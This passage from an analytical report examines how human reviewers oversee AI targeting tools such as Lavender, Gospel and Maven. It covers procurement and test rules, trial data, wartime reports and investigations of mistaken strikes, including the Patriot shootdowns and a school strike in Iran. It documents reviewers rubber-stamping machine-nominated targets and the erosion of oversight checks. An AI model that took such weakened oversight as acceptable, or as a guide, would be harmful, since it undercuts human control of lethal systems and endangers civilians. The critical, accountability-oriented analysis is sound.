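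Suppliers may not have to meet these requirements unless their contracts include them. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, a 2026 brief from a Washington think tank, found that the duties to monitor performance and reassess modified models had not yet become concrete contract terms. As a result, a unit that needed to roll back an update might have no contractual right to use the old version.

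### NATO's principles and legal reviews

NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. The reliability principle calls for testing and assurance throughout a system's life, but none of the six specifies how to measure what users contribute. The alliance's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board has been working on a certification standard that could provide that detail. JSP 936 described the standard as still in development in November 2024. Four months later NATO bought a version of Maven for its own headquarters. It had stated the requirement six months before the purchase.

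Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. This duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts one. Britain is a party to the protocol, and the United States, which is not, conducts legal reviews of its weapons as a matter of policy. States carry out these reviews themselves and need not publish them.

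It is open to dispute whether Article 36 requires a review of software that only gives advice. Klaudia Klonowska argued in 2022 that the article should cover decision-support systems that shape decisions about the use of force. A state that classifies its target-nomination software as an ordinary planning tool may never review it under Article 36, even if officers follow nearly all of its nominations.

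The ICRC's non-binding 2006 guide to legal reviews calls for a new review when a state modifies a weapon it has already reviewed, but it does not settle how large the modification must be. Lowering the confidence score at which software nominates a vehicle as a target might require a new review, because the software would then propose attacks on vehicles it previously left out.

A lawyer making that judgement needs the results of tests with users, because the legality of an attack can depend on whether anyone can notice a wrong label. Under JSP 936, teams must analyse which tasks people and AI will perform, and the analysis must supply evidence for legal reviews.

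| | US test manual | UK JSP 936 | NATO principles | Article 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative users | Required by general test law | Mandatory, including after retraining | Not specified | Not specified |
| Measures of human involvement | A list of measures, no pass mark | Acceptance criteria that each project sets | None | None |
| Retests after updates | Programme manager sets the triggers | Mandatory for old and new behaviour | Testing throughout the system's life | ICRC guide includes modified weapons |
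| Independent auditors | Separate test agencies with withheld data | Recommended for large or risky projects | Certification standard in development in 2024 | The state reviews itself |

### Whether a programme office would find the rules

A requirement in one document has little effect if the people buying the software work from a different one. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined this problem in the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software. They used two invented examples. The first, Targeting AI, combines camera, radar and signals data into targeting recommendations that a person approves. The second is a conventional program that calculates fuel-efficient flight plans.

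They then took both programmes through the pathway's planning phase in five episodes: data rights, testing, cybersecurity, maintenance over the system's life, and human oversight. For each episode, they looked up which documents a programme office would have to write and what the rules required in them. They rated the guidance "explicit" if it contained a direct instruction, "partial" if it was relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and "absent" if there was none.

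For Targeting AI, only testing received an "explicit" rating, and only because the Pentagon's AI office had published supplementary guidance. The other four were rated "partial". Lugo and Davis found many principles on accountability and the ability to switch a system off, but the pathway requires no plan for human oversight, and none of its decision gates includes a check on whether a person can really supervise the system. A programme could therefore enter development with no documented limits on the system's use and no technical way to override it.

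The same rules worked well enough for flight planning. The user can check a route against known figures for fuel, weight and weather, so ordinary usability testing covers most of what needs testing. But a person who supervises targeting AI has to notice when the model makes a plausible recommendation in conditions it handles badly.

Lugo and Davis also warn of "procedural flattening", in which a programme office treats a new model as a routine software update. The rules support monitoring after purchase but set no standard for how much drift should lead to retraining or a new approval, so the office has to invent one or accept the supplier's.

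Only the author with experience in defence acquisition assigned these ratings, so there is no measure of whether a second expert would agree. Lugo and Davis studied documents and an imaginary programme, and a competent office might do much better than the rules require.

The study's list of governing documents, compiled in November 2025, also omits the operational-test manual that took effect 11 months earlier. The manual requires every test strategy to include a plan for evaluating human-machine teaming, which might have raised the study's rating for human oversight. It would not have supplied the missing gate, because a programme that includes the plan can still go ahead after poor results from its reviewers. An expert study of the rules left out this manual, which suggests that a busy programme office could miss it too.

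Lugo and Davis propose a separate AI branch of the pathway, with compulsory content on oversight. A simple rule could require testers to measure how often representative users, at the expected workload, catch the system's errors and how often they reject its correct outputs, before anyone approves the system for use.

### What official trials have measured

Published military trials have mostly measured speed. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments in Nevada called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the second experiment, operators and software teams worked on matching aircraft and weapons to targets. The Air Force reported that the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams, with a similar error rate.

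A system that makes 30 times as many proposals at the same error rate also makes 30 times as many wrong ones. Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each option would need 50 minutes to review the options for one problem. In practice, the software has to select the few options the officer sees, and an audit would have to test that selection too.

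In the third experiment, people typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software was up to 90 per cent faster, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options met the same standard. Comparing the best tool with typical people overstates what an average tool would add. The gap is still large, and it counts against assuming that a plan is safer because a person drew it up unaided.

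Results also varied between trials. In September 2025 Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, said at a conference that software had been much faster than people but that not all of its plans were viable.

The Air Force published figures on the quality of the proposals but not on how often operators rejected the unsound ones, so the figures cannot show whether human judgement improved the outcome. The Air Force could test this with little effort by giving operators a mixture of sound and unsound plans from the same experiments and recording which ones they approve.

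Army exercises have had a similar emphasis. The 18th Airborne Corps has used Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. CSET, which studied the corps, reported in 2024 that a targeting cell of about 20 people could do work comparable to that of more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps aimed to make 1,000 good targeting decisions in an hour. If those 20 people shared the decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per target. That may be enough to reject an obvious mistake, but it is a fifth of the six minutes that a careful check took in the earlier example.

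Comparisons of staff numbers also don't show what the other 1,980 people contributed. Some only copied data between systems, which software can do better. Others may have caught errors while copying it, and nobody would notice that those checks were gone until a bad target got through.

Independent evaluation of users is possible. *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022) describes Athena AI, an Australian decision aid whose testing included a human-factors evaluation by government scientists. University researchers worked on turning Australia's military ethics doctrine into evaluation measures, and the company worked with a specialist firm on legal compliance. This work combined technical, human and legal evidence about one product, whereas American and British rules tend to spread such evidence over several offices.

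Tests of the software alone are a weaker guide. Britain's AI Model Arena runs models through realistic missions with varied inputs and hostile interference, but CSIS found no set process for feeding its results into monitoring once a model is in service. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, cautions that technical measures may not match performance in operations. An arena score can help a buyer choose between models, but the unit still has to test its own analysts with the chosen model.

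### Faster fielding with fewer overseers

The Pentagon has been shortening the time available for such tests and reducing the staff who oversee them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. In his memorandum, he described some of the office's functions as redundant and estimated that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless.

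The cut halved the central office that reviews trial plans and reports independently to Congress. The people who run the trials work for the armed services, so the cut did not remove them. The central office also wrote the operational-test manual, so it would be the natural choice to write the missing procedures for generative AI.

In January 2026 Hegseth's AI strategy set a goal of giving the department the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. It argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning models that do not behave entirely as intended. Britain also has a new route for buying software and AI, which since April 2026 has aimed to award contracts in three months. Contracts worth more than £20 million had previously taken an average of 6.5 years, according to CSIS.

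The official case for fielding military AI quickly is partly about keeping up with opponents. *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), published by the British government in June, says that AI has accelerated battlefield decisions and that model capabilities double every four months. At that rate capability grows eightfold in a year, so a model that spent a year in testing would enter service far less capable than a new one that an opponent fielded without that delay. Slow testing can also lead to deaths if it keeps a more accurate system out of use.

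Some advocates of fielding military AI faster also want better testing. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* treats speed and rigour as both essential, and argues that the Pentagon must field AI faster than it ever has to remain competitive. CNAS recommends adapting safety rules for tests of uncrewed systems, since a crash during a trial puts fewer people at risk. This could save time without weakening the evidence about how a system performs.

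The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued in April 2026 that oversight is hard to add once a programme is under way, because the programme gains supporters, units come to depend on it and doctrine adapts to it. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, raises concerns about human control in Britain's plans and criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, an auditor cannot tell which approved targets were mistakes.

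Testing the reviewers need not slow a system down. The seeded test proposed earlier took each analyst six hours, which fits easily into 30 days. If a new model arrived every month, the tests would take each analyst 72 hours a year, or about two working weeks. That is a substantial burden for a busy headquarters, but small compared with the consequences of approving bad targets. Finding enough independent examiners is harder, and cuts to test staff worsen the problem.

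When the Pentagon launched its Agent Network programme in June 2026, it said that AI agents would continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. Richard and colleagues report that the announcement promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding.

The promise is hard to judge because the rules for keeping it are incomplete. The 2024 manual does not cover agents that run on language models, as most current ones do. Richard and colleagues add that agentic systems weaken the assumptions behind ordinary tests, so results may satisfy the department's process requirements without showing how the system will behave in service. The department could make the promise checkable by naming an examiner outside the programme, publishing the human-machine measures it will use and specifying which results would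 stop deployment.

### Checklists that serve delivery

More rules could also make things worse if they produce paperwork that helps a project pass its next milestone without showing whether the reviewers are paying attention. The Ministry of Defence has anticipated this complaint in its guide for suppliers, which describes assurance as a cyclical process rather than a one-off "tick-box" exercise, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. But the guide also supplies templates and checklists, and the supplier and the project team both want these completed so that work can continue.

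Checklists are good at catching omissions that someone can verify by looking, such as a missing right to the old version of a model or a log that does not record which images an analyst opened. They are poor at detecting whether the analyst understood those images. One improvement is to replace questions about whether something took place with questions about results. For example, "Have reviewers completed training?", which is easy to answer with a yes, could become "What share of seeded errors did reviewers catch at 60 files per shift, and who ran the test?", which can reveal poor performance.

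Someone with no stake in delivering the system then has to check the results. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), which tested an assurance framework on two civilian AI systems, argues that outside assessors reduce conflicts of interest and make findings more credible. It also found that weak incentives and limited resources hold back this work. techUK's *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security* reports that supply of and demand for AI assurance services are both limited in British defence. If a ministry requires outside audits before there are enough qualified auditors, the auditors may just complete the same checklists, so it would do better to begin with the few systems that nominate targets.

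### A legal minimum of human involvement

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording leaves commanders room to adapt, but it gives auditors no threshold to apply. A military department can also waive or rewrite its own directives. Some critics therefore want a legislature to set a minimum level of human judgment.

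ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that have to react faster would be exempt. The group cites research, including a study of drivers in automated cars, to argue that people need at least about three seconds to form even a basic picture of a situation and that their understanding improves little after about seven.

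Five seconds is a weak safeguard. ARI argues that the difference between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, as it did when a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003. It presents the five seconds as a precondition for judgement that would have to be supplemented by other measures, such as training. Understanding a traffic scene is also easier than telling whether a vehicle under a tarpaulin is a tank.

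The time limit would not cover most decision-support systems, because it applies to weapons that engage autonomously. An officer who approved names on a target list at one per second would not violate the limit. Extending it to systems that give advice would make it apply to that officer, but it would also encourage others to wait five seconds and click. No single duration suits both a missile warning and a building that a unit has watched for a month.

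ARI's second proposal, which is more relevant to decision support, would require AI systems to meet standards for robustness, oversight and explainability before the government awards a contract. Suppliers would also have to document known failure modes, which examiners could use to design realistic seeded errors. But a supplier may replace its model within months, and a certificate issued before the contract would describe only the original.

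A law on decision support could instead make the tests compulsory and leave the thresholds to regulations that officials can update. It might require an independent test of reviewers before a target-nominating system enters service and after every change of model. The results would go to a legislative committee, in secret if necessary. Commanders could still get an emergency waiver, as long as it expired and the committee was told how often they used it.

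## What reports on systems in use reveal about human review

Exercises show how reviewers act when examiners are present. Public evidence about how they act in war comes mostly from users who spoke to journalists, from the armed forces that own the systems, and from researchers who rely on both. Nadibaidze and colleagues reviewed such reports from Gaza, Ukraine and American operations. They could not independently verify the reports, and treat them as signs of a trend rather than definitive descriptions of particular systems.

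### Two accounts of Lavender

The most detailed account of human review comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war. They said the Lavender system scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, based on their resemblance to known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people as possible targets.

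According to the officers, Lavender was at first only an auxiliary tool. Intelligence staff then manually checked a random sample of several hundred of the people it had selected, and found that it had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. About two weeks into the war, the army authorised officers to adopt its lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the system had chosen someone. An officer whom the article calls B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, checking only that the person was a man. The armed groups had no women in their military wings, so a woman's voice on the phone meant the system had made a mistake.

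The Israel Defense Forces reject this account. The IDF (2024), in a statement on its intelligence tools last updated in October 2026, calls Lavender a database that cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups. The IDF says an analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. It says inclusion in the database cannot be the sole basis for calling someone a target, and that it assesses expected civilian harm separately for every strike.

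The statement describes rules, but doesn't give review times, the number of rejected names or details of what commanders authorised in October 2023. Officers could have spent 20 seconds on a name even if the procedure required far more. But the two accounts contradict each other on whether the army approved the shortcut, as +972's sources say it did.

An earlier IDF reply is harder to reconcile with other evidence. In April 2024 the IDF told the Guardian that it used no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". Yet +972 had obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of a military AI centre described software that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his staff ranked the results and set a threshold. He was describing a system from 2021, did not call it Lavender, and stressed that people made the decisions.

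Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the military does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. According to Nadibaidze and colleagues' summary of the essay, Lavender may have been designed to store intelligence but used in practice to validate targets. This would explain why the two sides describe the same software so differently.

The testimony is also limited because it comes from six anonymous officers, who cannot speak for every unit. +972 shared their accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024), so the Guardian's coverage is not independent confirmation. The officers also disagree about timing. One said that mass bombing of junior militants ended after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs, which is about when the army reportedly approved unchecked use of the lists. Another said that the full lists went into the tracking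 software some weeks later. If the first officer is right, unchecked names led to fewer strikes than the figure of 37,000 might suggest. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully judge the claims unless the military opens its systems to inspection.

### The sample check as an audit

If the officers' account is accurate, the army carried out a kind of audit, and parts of it were sound. Staff chose the names at random and checked them by hand before relying on the system. For a random sample of n names, of which 90 per cent are correct, the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is about 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / n). The article does not give the exact sample size, so the table applies this formula to three sizes that "several hundred" could mean. The last column is illustrative and assumes that the sample's error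 rate held for all 37,000 names.

| Sample size | Margin of error | Wrong names among 37,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | ±3.4 points | 2,400 to 5,000 |
| 500 | ±2.6 points | 2,700 to 4,700 |
| 900 | ±2.0 points | 3,000 to 4,400 |

The central estimate is 3,700 people. These would be people whom Lavender marked, not confirmed deaths, since the army did not attack everyone on the list. But an attack on one of them could also kill their family, because the army usually bombed these targets at home, according to the officers.

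The sample was large enough to estimate an error rate, but the check may have measured affiliation with Hamas rather than membership of its military wing. The article describes it as a test of affiliation, yet describes the remaining 10 per cent as people outside the military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza, so a police officer or civil defence worker could be affiliated without being a fighter. If the checkers counted such people as correct, more than 10 per cent of the people in the sample were not fighters. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data had included civil defence workers under the label "Hamas operative".

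The check also came before the last steps of an attack. B. said that most mistakes occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, and the army then bombed that person at home. Staff could have confirmed that the phone's original owner belonged to Hamas and still missed this error.

A single test result would also have soon become outdated. B. said that on days with too few targets, officers attacked people with lower scores. Suppose that 20,000 names pass a high threshold and 10 per cent of them are wrong. If lowering the threshold adds 17,000 names, of which 30 per cent are wrong, the full list contains 7,100 errors, or 19 per cent, although the software has not changed. People in Gaza also changed phones constantly, and the officers said that mass displacement later made the databases and house-locating software less reliable. The officers described only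 one check and no condition that would have required another.

The check measured the system, not its reviewers. Reportedly, nobody gave officers a set of names that included known mistakes to see how many they would catch. They would have caught almost none of the men marked in error, because they only had to check whether the person was male. Giving B. ten minutes per name would not have helped unless he also had to check something else.

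The army reportedly treated 90 per cent accuracy as a reason to reduce human review, even though a 10 per cent error rate is a reason to do it. One source defended this, saying that in war there was no time to investigate every junior militant. If a proper check took an analyst one hour per name and caught half of the 3,700 errors expected in a list of 37,000, reviewing the whole list would take 37,000 hours and remove 1,850 people, or 20 hours of work for each person removed.

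B. offered a better argument for relying on Lavender. He trusted its statistics more than the judgement of a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger could well make reviewers less accurate than Lavender. The army could have tested this by giving officers a sample of the same names without the scores and comparing their errors with Lavender's.

### Pressure to produce targets

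Another Israeli system, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), suggests buildings and other objects rather than people as targets. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite testimony that staff worked through its suggestions with a checklist, had no time to examine a target closely and felt judged by how many targets they produced. The military says analysts must independently examine the basis of every suggestion. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in just over two months. The military said Gospel helped it find targets quickly while reducing civilian casualties, but critics called the system unproven.

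Reviewing a system's output with a checklist can expose more errors than checking a person's sex, so evidence about a system reviewed one way should not be used to judge a system reviewed the other way. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) combines testimony about both systems. The chapter also relies on +972's investigations, so it offers an interpretation of what happened but no new evidence.

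The reports distinguish time pressure inherent in a situation from time pressure that commanders create. An intercontinental missile arrives in less than 30 minutes, regardless of anyone's orders. In Gaza, sources attributed the hurry to superiors, in a targeting division that had reportedly gone from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. B. said he reviewed "dozens" of names daily. At 20 seconds each, even 90 names would take only half an hour. He had other duties, but the rule about what to check seems to have limited his review more than the length of his shift did.

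Amoroso and colleagues add that an officer who overrides the machine may take personal blame if the decision turns out badly, whereas one who follows it can blame the machine. An auditor should therefore collect the orders and appraisal criteria along with the review times, since commanders can remove any pressure they created.

### Maven from 2024 to the war in Iran

In February 2024 Bloomberg's Katrina Manson reported that people using Maven could approve 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. That is one every 45 seconds instead of one every two minutes. Analysts reportedly recognised tanks correctly 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven, or 30 per cent in cloud or snow. These percentages don't measure how many of Maven's "tank" labels were wrong, which is mainly what a reviewer deciding on a strike needs to know. A system could miss 40 of 100 tanks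 without ever labelling a tractor as a tank.

Officials gave a more favourable account. Nadibaidze and colleagues quote the director of the agency then running Maven's image analysis, who claimed in May 2024 that Maven's models matched or exceeded human performance. A US Central Command official said that people had double-checked Maven's outputs before more than 85 strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. Neither statement included the number of outputs that people had rejected.

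The 2024 figures are out of date. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* One estimate, based partly on growth claims by its supplier, Palantir, put the number of users at about 80,000. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make Maven a formal, long-term acquisition programme. In one interface, a user can now select a target that the software has detected, compare the available aircraft or weapons, order the strike and watch the result.

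Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that language models also raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, while people's ability to cross-check the results was quietly eroding. The increase alone does not prove that checking has weakened, because a force with tens of thousands of users could assign more people to it. At six minutes each, 5,000 checks would take 500 hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. The published figures do not include how many people are assigned to checking.

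CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without reducing the quality of judgement, but it presents no measurements of reviewers' judgement. Drew Cukor, the programme's founding director, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it. If a target took an hour, that left less than two minutes for analysis. If software cut the hour to six minutes, and assembling data took one of them, analysts would have five minutes for analysis. Faster targeting could therefore give people more time to think, depending on how many extra targets their commanders send them.

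It also says that Maven's performance has improved dramatically since 2024, but it gives no error rates. Any new rate would need to be reported with the location where it was measured, because performance can vary widely between places. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book on Maven, reports that the models' success rate fell from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people stood against green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine, the models also had trouble with tanks that had lost their turrets.

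Maven's language model is also due to change. Maven has used Anthropic's Claude, but in 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over limits on military use, and told its vendors to remove Claude from their work for the department. Anthropic has challenged the designation in court. CSIS describes why installing a replacement on classified networks is technically difficult, but does not mention a plan to retest the people who would have to learn the new model's errors.

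### Decision times in Ukraine

Reports on Ukraine with an identifiable source give times in minutes, while the figure of two to five seconds sometimes quoted for decisions there has no clear origin. NV's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes* relays a New York Times report that Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management system, cut the time between detecting and striking a target from about 20 minutes to between three and five. An unnamed observer told Army Technology that both sides commonly take five minutes for tactical decisions and 30 for operational ones.

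Neither figure measures review time, because the interval between detection and strike also includes sending the coordinates, assigning a drone and flying it to the target. If those steps take four of the five minutes, the reviewer has one minute. Some much shorter figures describe only data processing. For instance, a Ukrainian minister said in 2023 that information took 28 seconds to pass through an intelligence system called Griselda, but that figure does not show how long anyone spent judging the information.

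The interval may also have shortened without reducing the time for review. In *What is the kill chain*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says that coordinating a fire mission by hand could take 15 to 20 minutes or longer. If software saved most of that time by replacing radio messages, an officer could still have as long to examine the target.

Reports from Ukraine suggest that its military is cautious about AI, but that troop shortages make this caution hard to sustain. In GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, an interviewee said that every branch of the military they had spoken to still distrusted the technology and wanted people in the loop. Some drones could carry chips for recognising targets and flying autonomously, but units did not let them choose and attack targets on their own. The Cipher Brief reports that front-line units have only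 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength, which leaves fewer people to examine what the drones find.

### Records that would settle the dispute

Some military lawyers and analysts doubt that any professional staff would approve a target just because a machine had nominated it. RUSI made this argument about Gospel, reasoning that commanders would probably want several people to cross-check a target before a strike, which would use up some of the time the software had saved. RUSI later acknowledged that the reports on Lavender had challenged many assumptions about the military's use of AI.

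"Vetting" can also mean different things. B. said that each strike on a man marked by Lavender remained "subject to an examination of collateral damage". A staff could therefore truthfully say that it vetted every strike, even if nobody had checked whether the man was a militant. An auditor has to ask which facts the staff checked, and internal records could show this. The two accounts of Lavender predict different entries:

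| Record | If analysts examined every name | If officers checked only the person's sex |
|---|---|---|
| Sources opened | Several for each name, including raw intelligence | Often just a voice recording |
| Review time | Longer, and varying with the case | About 20 seconds for nearly every name |
| Reasons for rejection | Wrong phone, shared name, civilian job | Almost always that the person was a woman |
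| Rejections, if 10 per cent of names were wrong | Near 10 per cent if analysts caught most errors | Far fewer, unless many of the wrong names were women |

The reasons for rejection would be more informative than the review times. If none of thousands of entries mentioned a borrowed phone, which B. called the most common source of error, analysts probably had not looked for one. Investigators would also need the dated orders and each day's threshold to tell whether officers followed the rules.

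Maven's records should be easier to assemble. A Pentagon official said that work now done in one system used to require eight or nine, and people moved detections between them by hand. A single interface could log every step, including the alternatives a user opened and the recommendations they rejected.

Outsiders rarely see such logs, partly for good reasons. A log can reveal which phones an army intercepts, and a militant who knew what raised his score could change his habits. But records of 20-second reviews could also be used as evidence in a war-crimes case, which gives an army another reason to withhold them. Suppliers also withhold information, and CSIS had to use unpublished Palantir documents to describe Maven's functions. In a 2026 interview with Manson for the Carnegie Endowment, the host said the American government would not disclose even which main AI systems it was using in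 war or what they did.

Even someone with access might struggle to trace a system's influence. In *AI in decision support systems*, a 2025 Project Ploughshares interview, Nadibaidze points out that such software can inform decisions directly and indirectly. A commander's log might record a human analyst's report as the basis for a strike without mentioning that the analyst had relied on the software's output to decide where to look.

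The public hears mainly from people with a reason to talk, such as officers troubled by what they did, officials defending their institutions and companies selling software. They are not a representative sample of reviewers. Inspectors with security clearance could draw one from the logs and publish a few summary figures, such as the median review time and the number of rejections for each broad reason, without identifying an informant or an intercepted phone. The share of errors that reviewers catch might have to stay secret for longer, since an enemy would learn from a low rate that its decoys were working.

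## What investigations of mistaken attacks show

An army's routine logs can show that an officer approved a file in 40 seconds, but they seldom show whether the target was identified correctly. After a mistaken attack, investigators know what the target actually was. They can recover what was on the screen, interview everyone who handled the file and trace an error back through several offices, sometimes over years. They can also ask what would have happened if somebody had waited.

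Once investigators know that a building was a school, they find it hard to judge how obvious this was before the attack, which psychologists call hindsight bias. They also see an unrepresentative set of decisions, because armed forces mostly investigate errors that somebody noticed and complained about. A shortcut that led to one of these errors may also have preceded hundreds of attacks that nobody examined. Investigations can therefore explain how an error happened, but they cannot show what share of errors human reviewers catch.

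### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003 one battery hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Between these two incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that was tracking his aircraft.

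A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, reconstructed the Tornado case. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their system classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado was descending to land, and its flight path met the system's criteria, which were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles worldwide. The aircraft did not answer the electronic query used to identify friendly aircraft, probably because its equipment for answering had failed. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence. The board thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

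Routine records of this engagement would have looked good, with a threat on the display, a failed identification check and a prompt response. Investigators could learn more because they knew what the crew had hit. The board found that the crew were fully trained, but that their training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on the weapons Iraq had or on spotting false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked wider information about which aircraft were nearby.

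The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reached similar conclusions in 2005. Operators had learned to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks, but in this war Iraq fired few ballistic missiles and coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The panel also noted that the identification equipment had performed badly in many exercises before the war, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

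John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied the crews' performance for the Army after the shootdowns. He found that Patriot had misclassified tracks in tests long before 2003, and that neither better software nor better training had dealt with the problem. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argued that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. He thought drill-based training taught crews to carry out procedures correctly without teaching them when the system was likely to be wrong.

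An audit could have found much of this before the war. The misclassifications were in test reports, the training syllabus had little on false alarms, and a seeded exercise with a friendly aircraft on a steep descent would have shown how crews responded. That exercise is easier to identify in hindsight, since an auditor in 2002 would have had to choose which error to test from a long list of possibilities. The test reports would have helped because they already recorded what kind of mistake the machine made.

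The Patriot lesson applies only partly to decision support, because Patriot was an automated weapon that people supervised. In the F/A-18 case, according to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not order them to fire, and the system launched because it was in automatic mode. A target list cannot launch a weapon. The crew who shot down the Tornado also believed that a missile was about to hit them, while staff preparing a list of fixed sites usually have days, and sometimes years, to look at each one. The effect of training people to trust a system without having them practise on its errors does carry over to decision support.

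### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Some facts about the attack do not depend on anonymous officials. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been inside the base's perimeter. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that the school had a website and had been visible online for years. The research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school,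 and ProPublica notes that the United States is the only party to the war known to possess Tomahawks.

The American government has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, has said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the base. In May he told Congress that the inquiry was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile site, according to Iran International's *CENTCOM chief says Iran school was on active missile site* (2026). A missile site next door would explain why planners were interested in the compound, but it would not make a walled-off school a military objective.

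The casualty figures differ. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm, counts at least 157 people killed and 95 wounded. According to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, a United Nations fact-finding mission also counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and the local prosecutor counted 156, including 120 schoolchildren. Earlier figures were higher. In March an NPR report on Michigan Public (2026) gave a figure of 165 or more, and the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, in a statement distributed by OHCHR (2026), cited a reported 168 victims, including pupils, teachers and other staff. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. Since 168 is the total in one account and the number of children in another, someone may have confused the two. The autumn counts are probably more accurate, because the investigators had more time to identify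 the victims.

### What officials have said about the unpublished inquiry

Most of what is known about the cause comes from people describing an inquiry that the Pentagon has not released. Within two weeks of the strike, they blamed old intelligence. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, had labelled the school building a military target when it passed the information to Central Command, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026). Central Command then used outdated information to create the strike coordinates, sources told Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore for CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

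In September Bloomberg published a longer investigation that cited officials involved in the review. According to a summary in a partisan newsletter, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a satellite image from 2018 already showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The summary adds that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. The Decoder, which relays the same reporting, also reports that the agency had been slow to move from its old target database to a new one.

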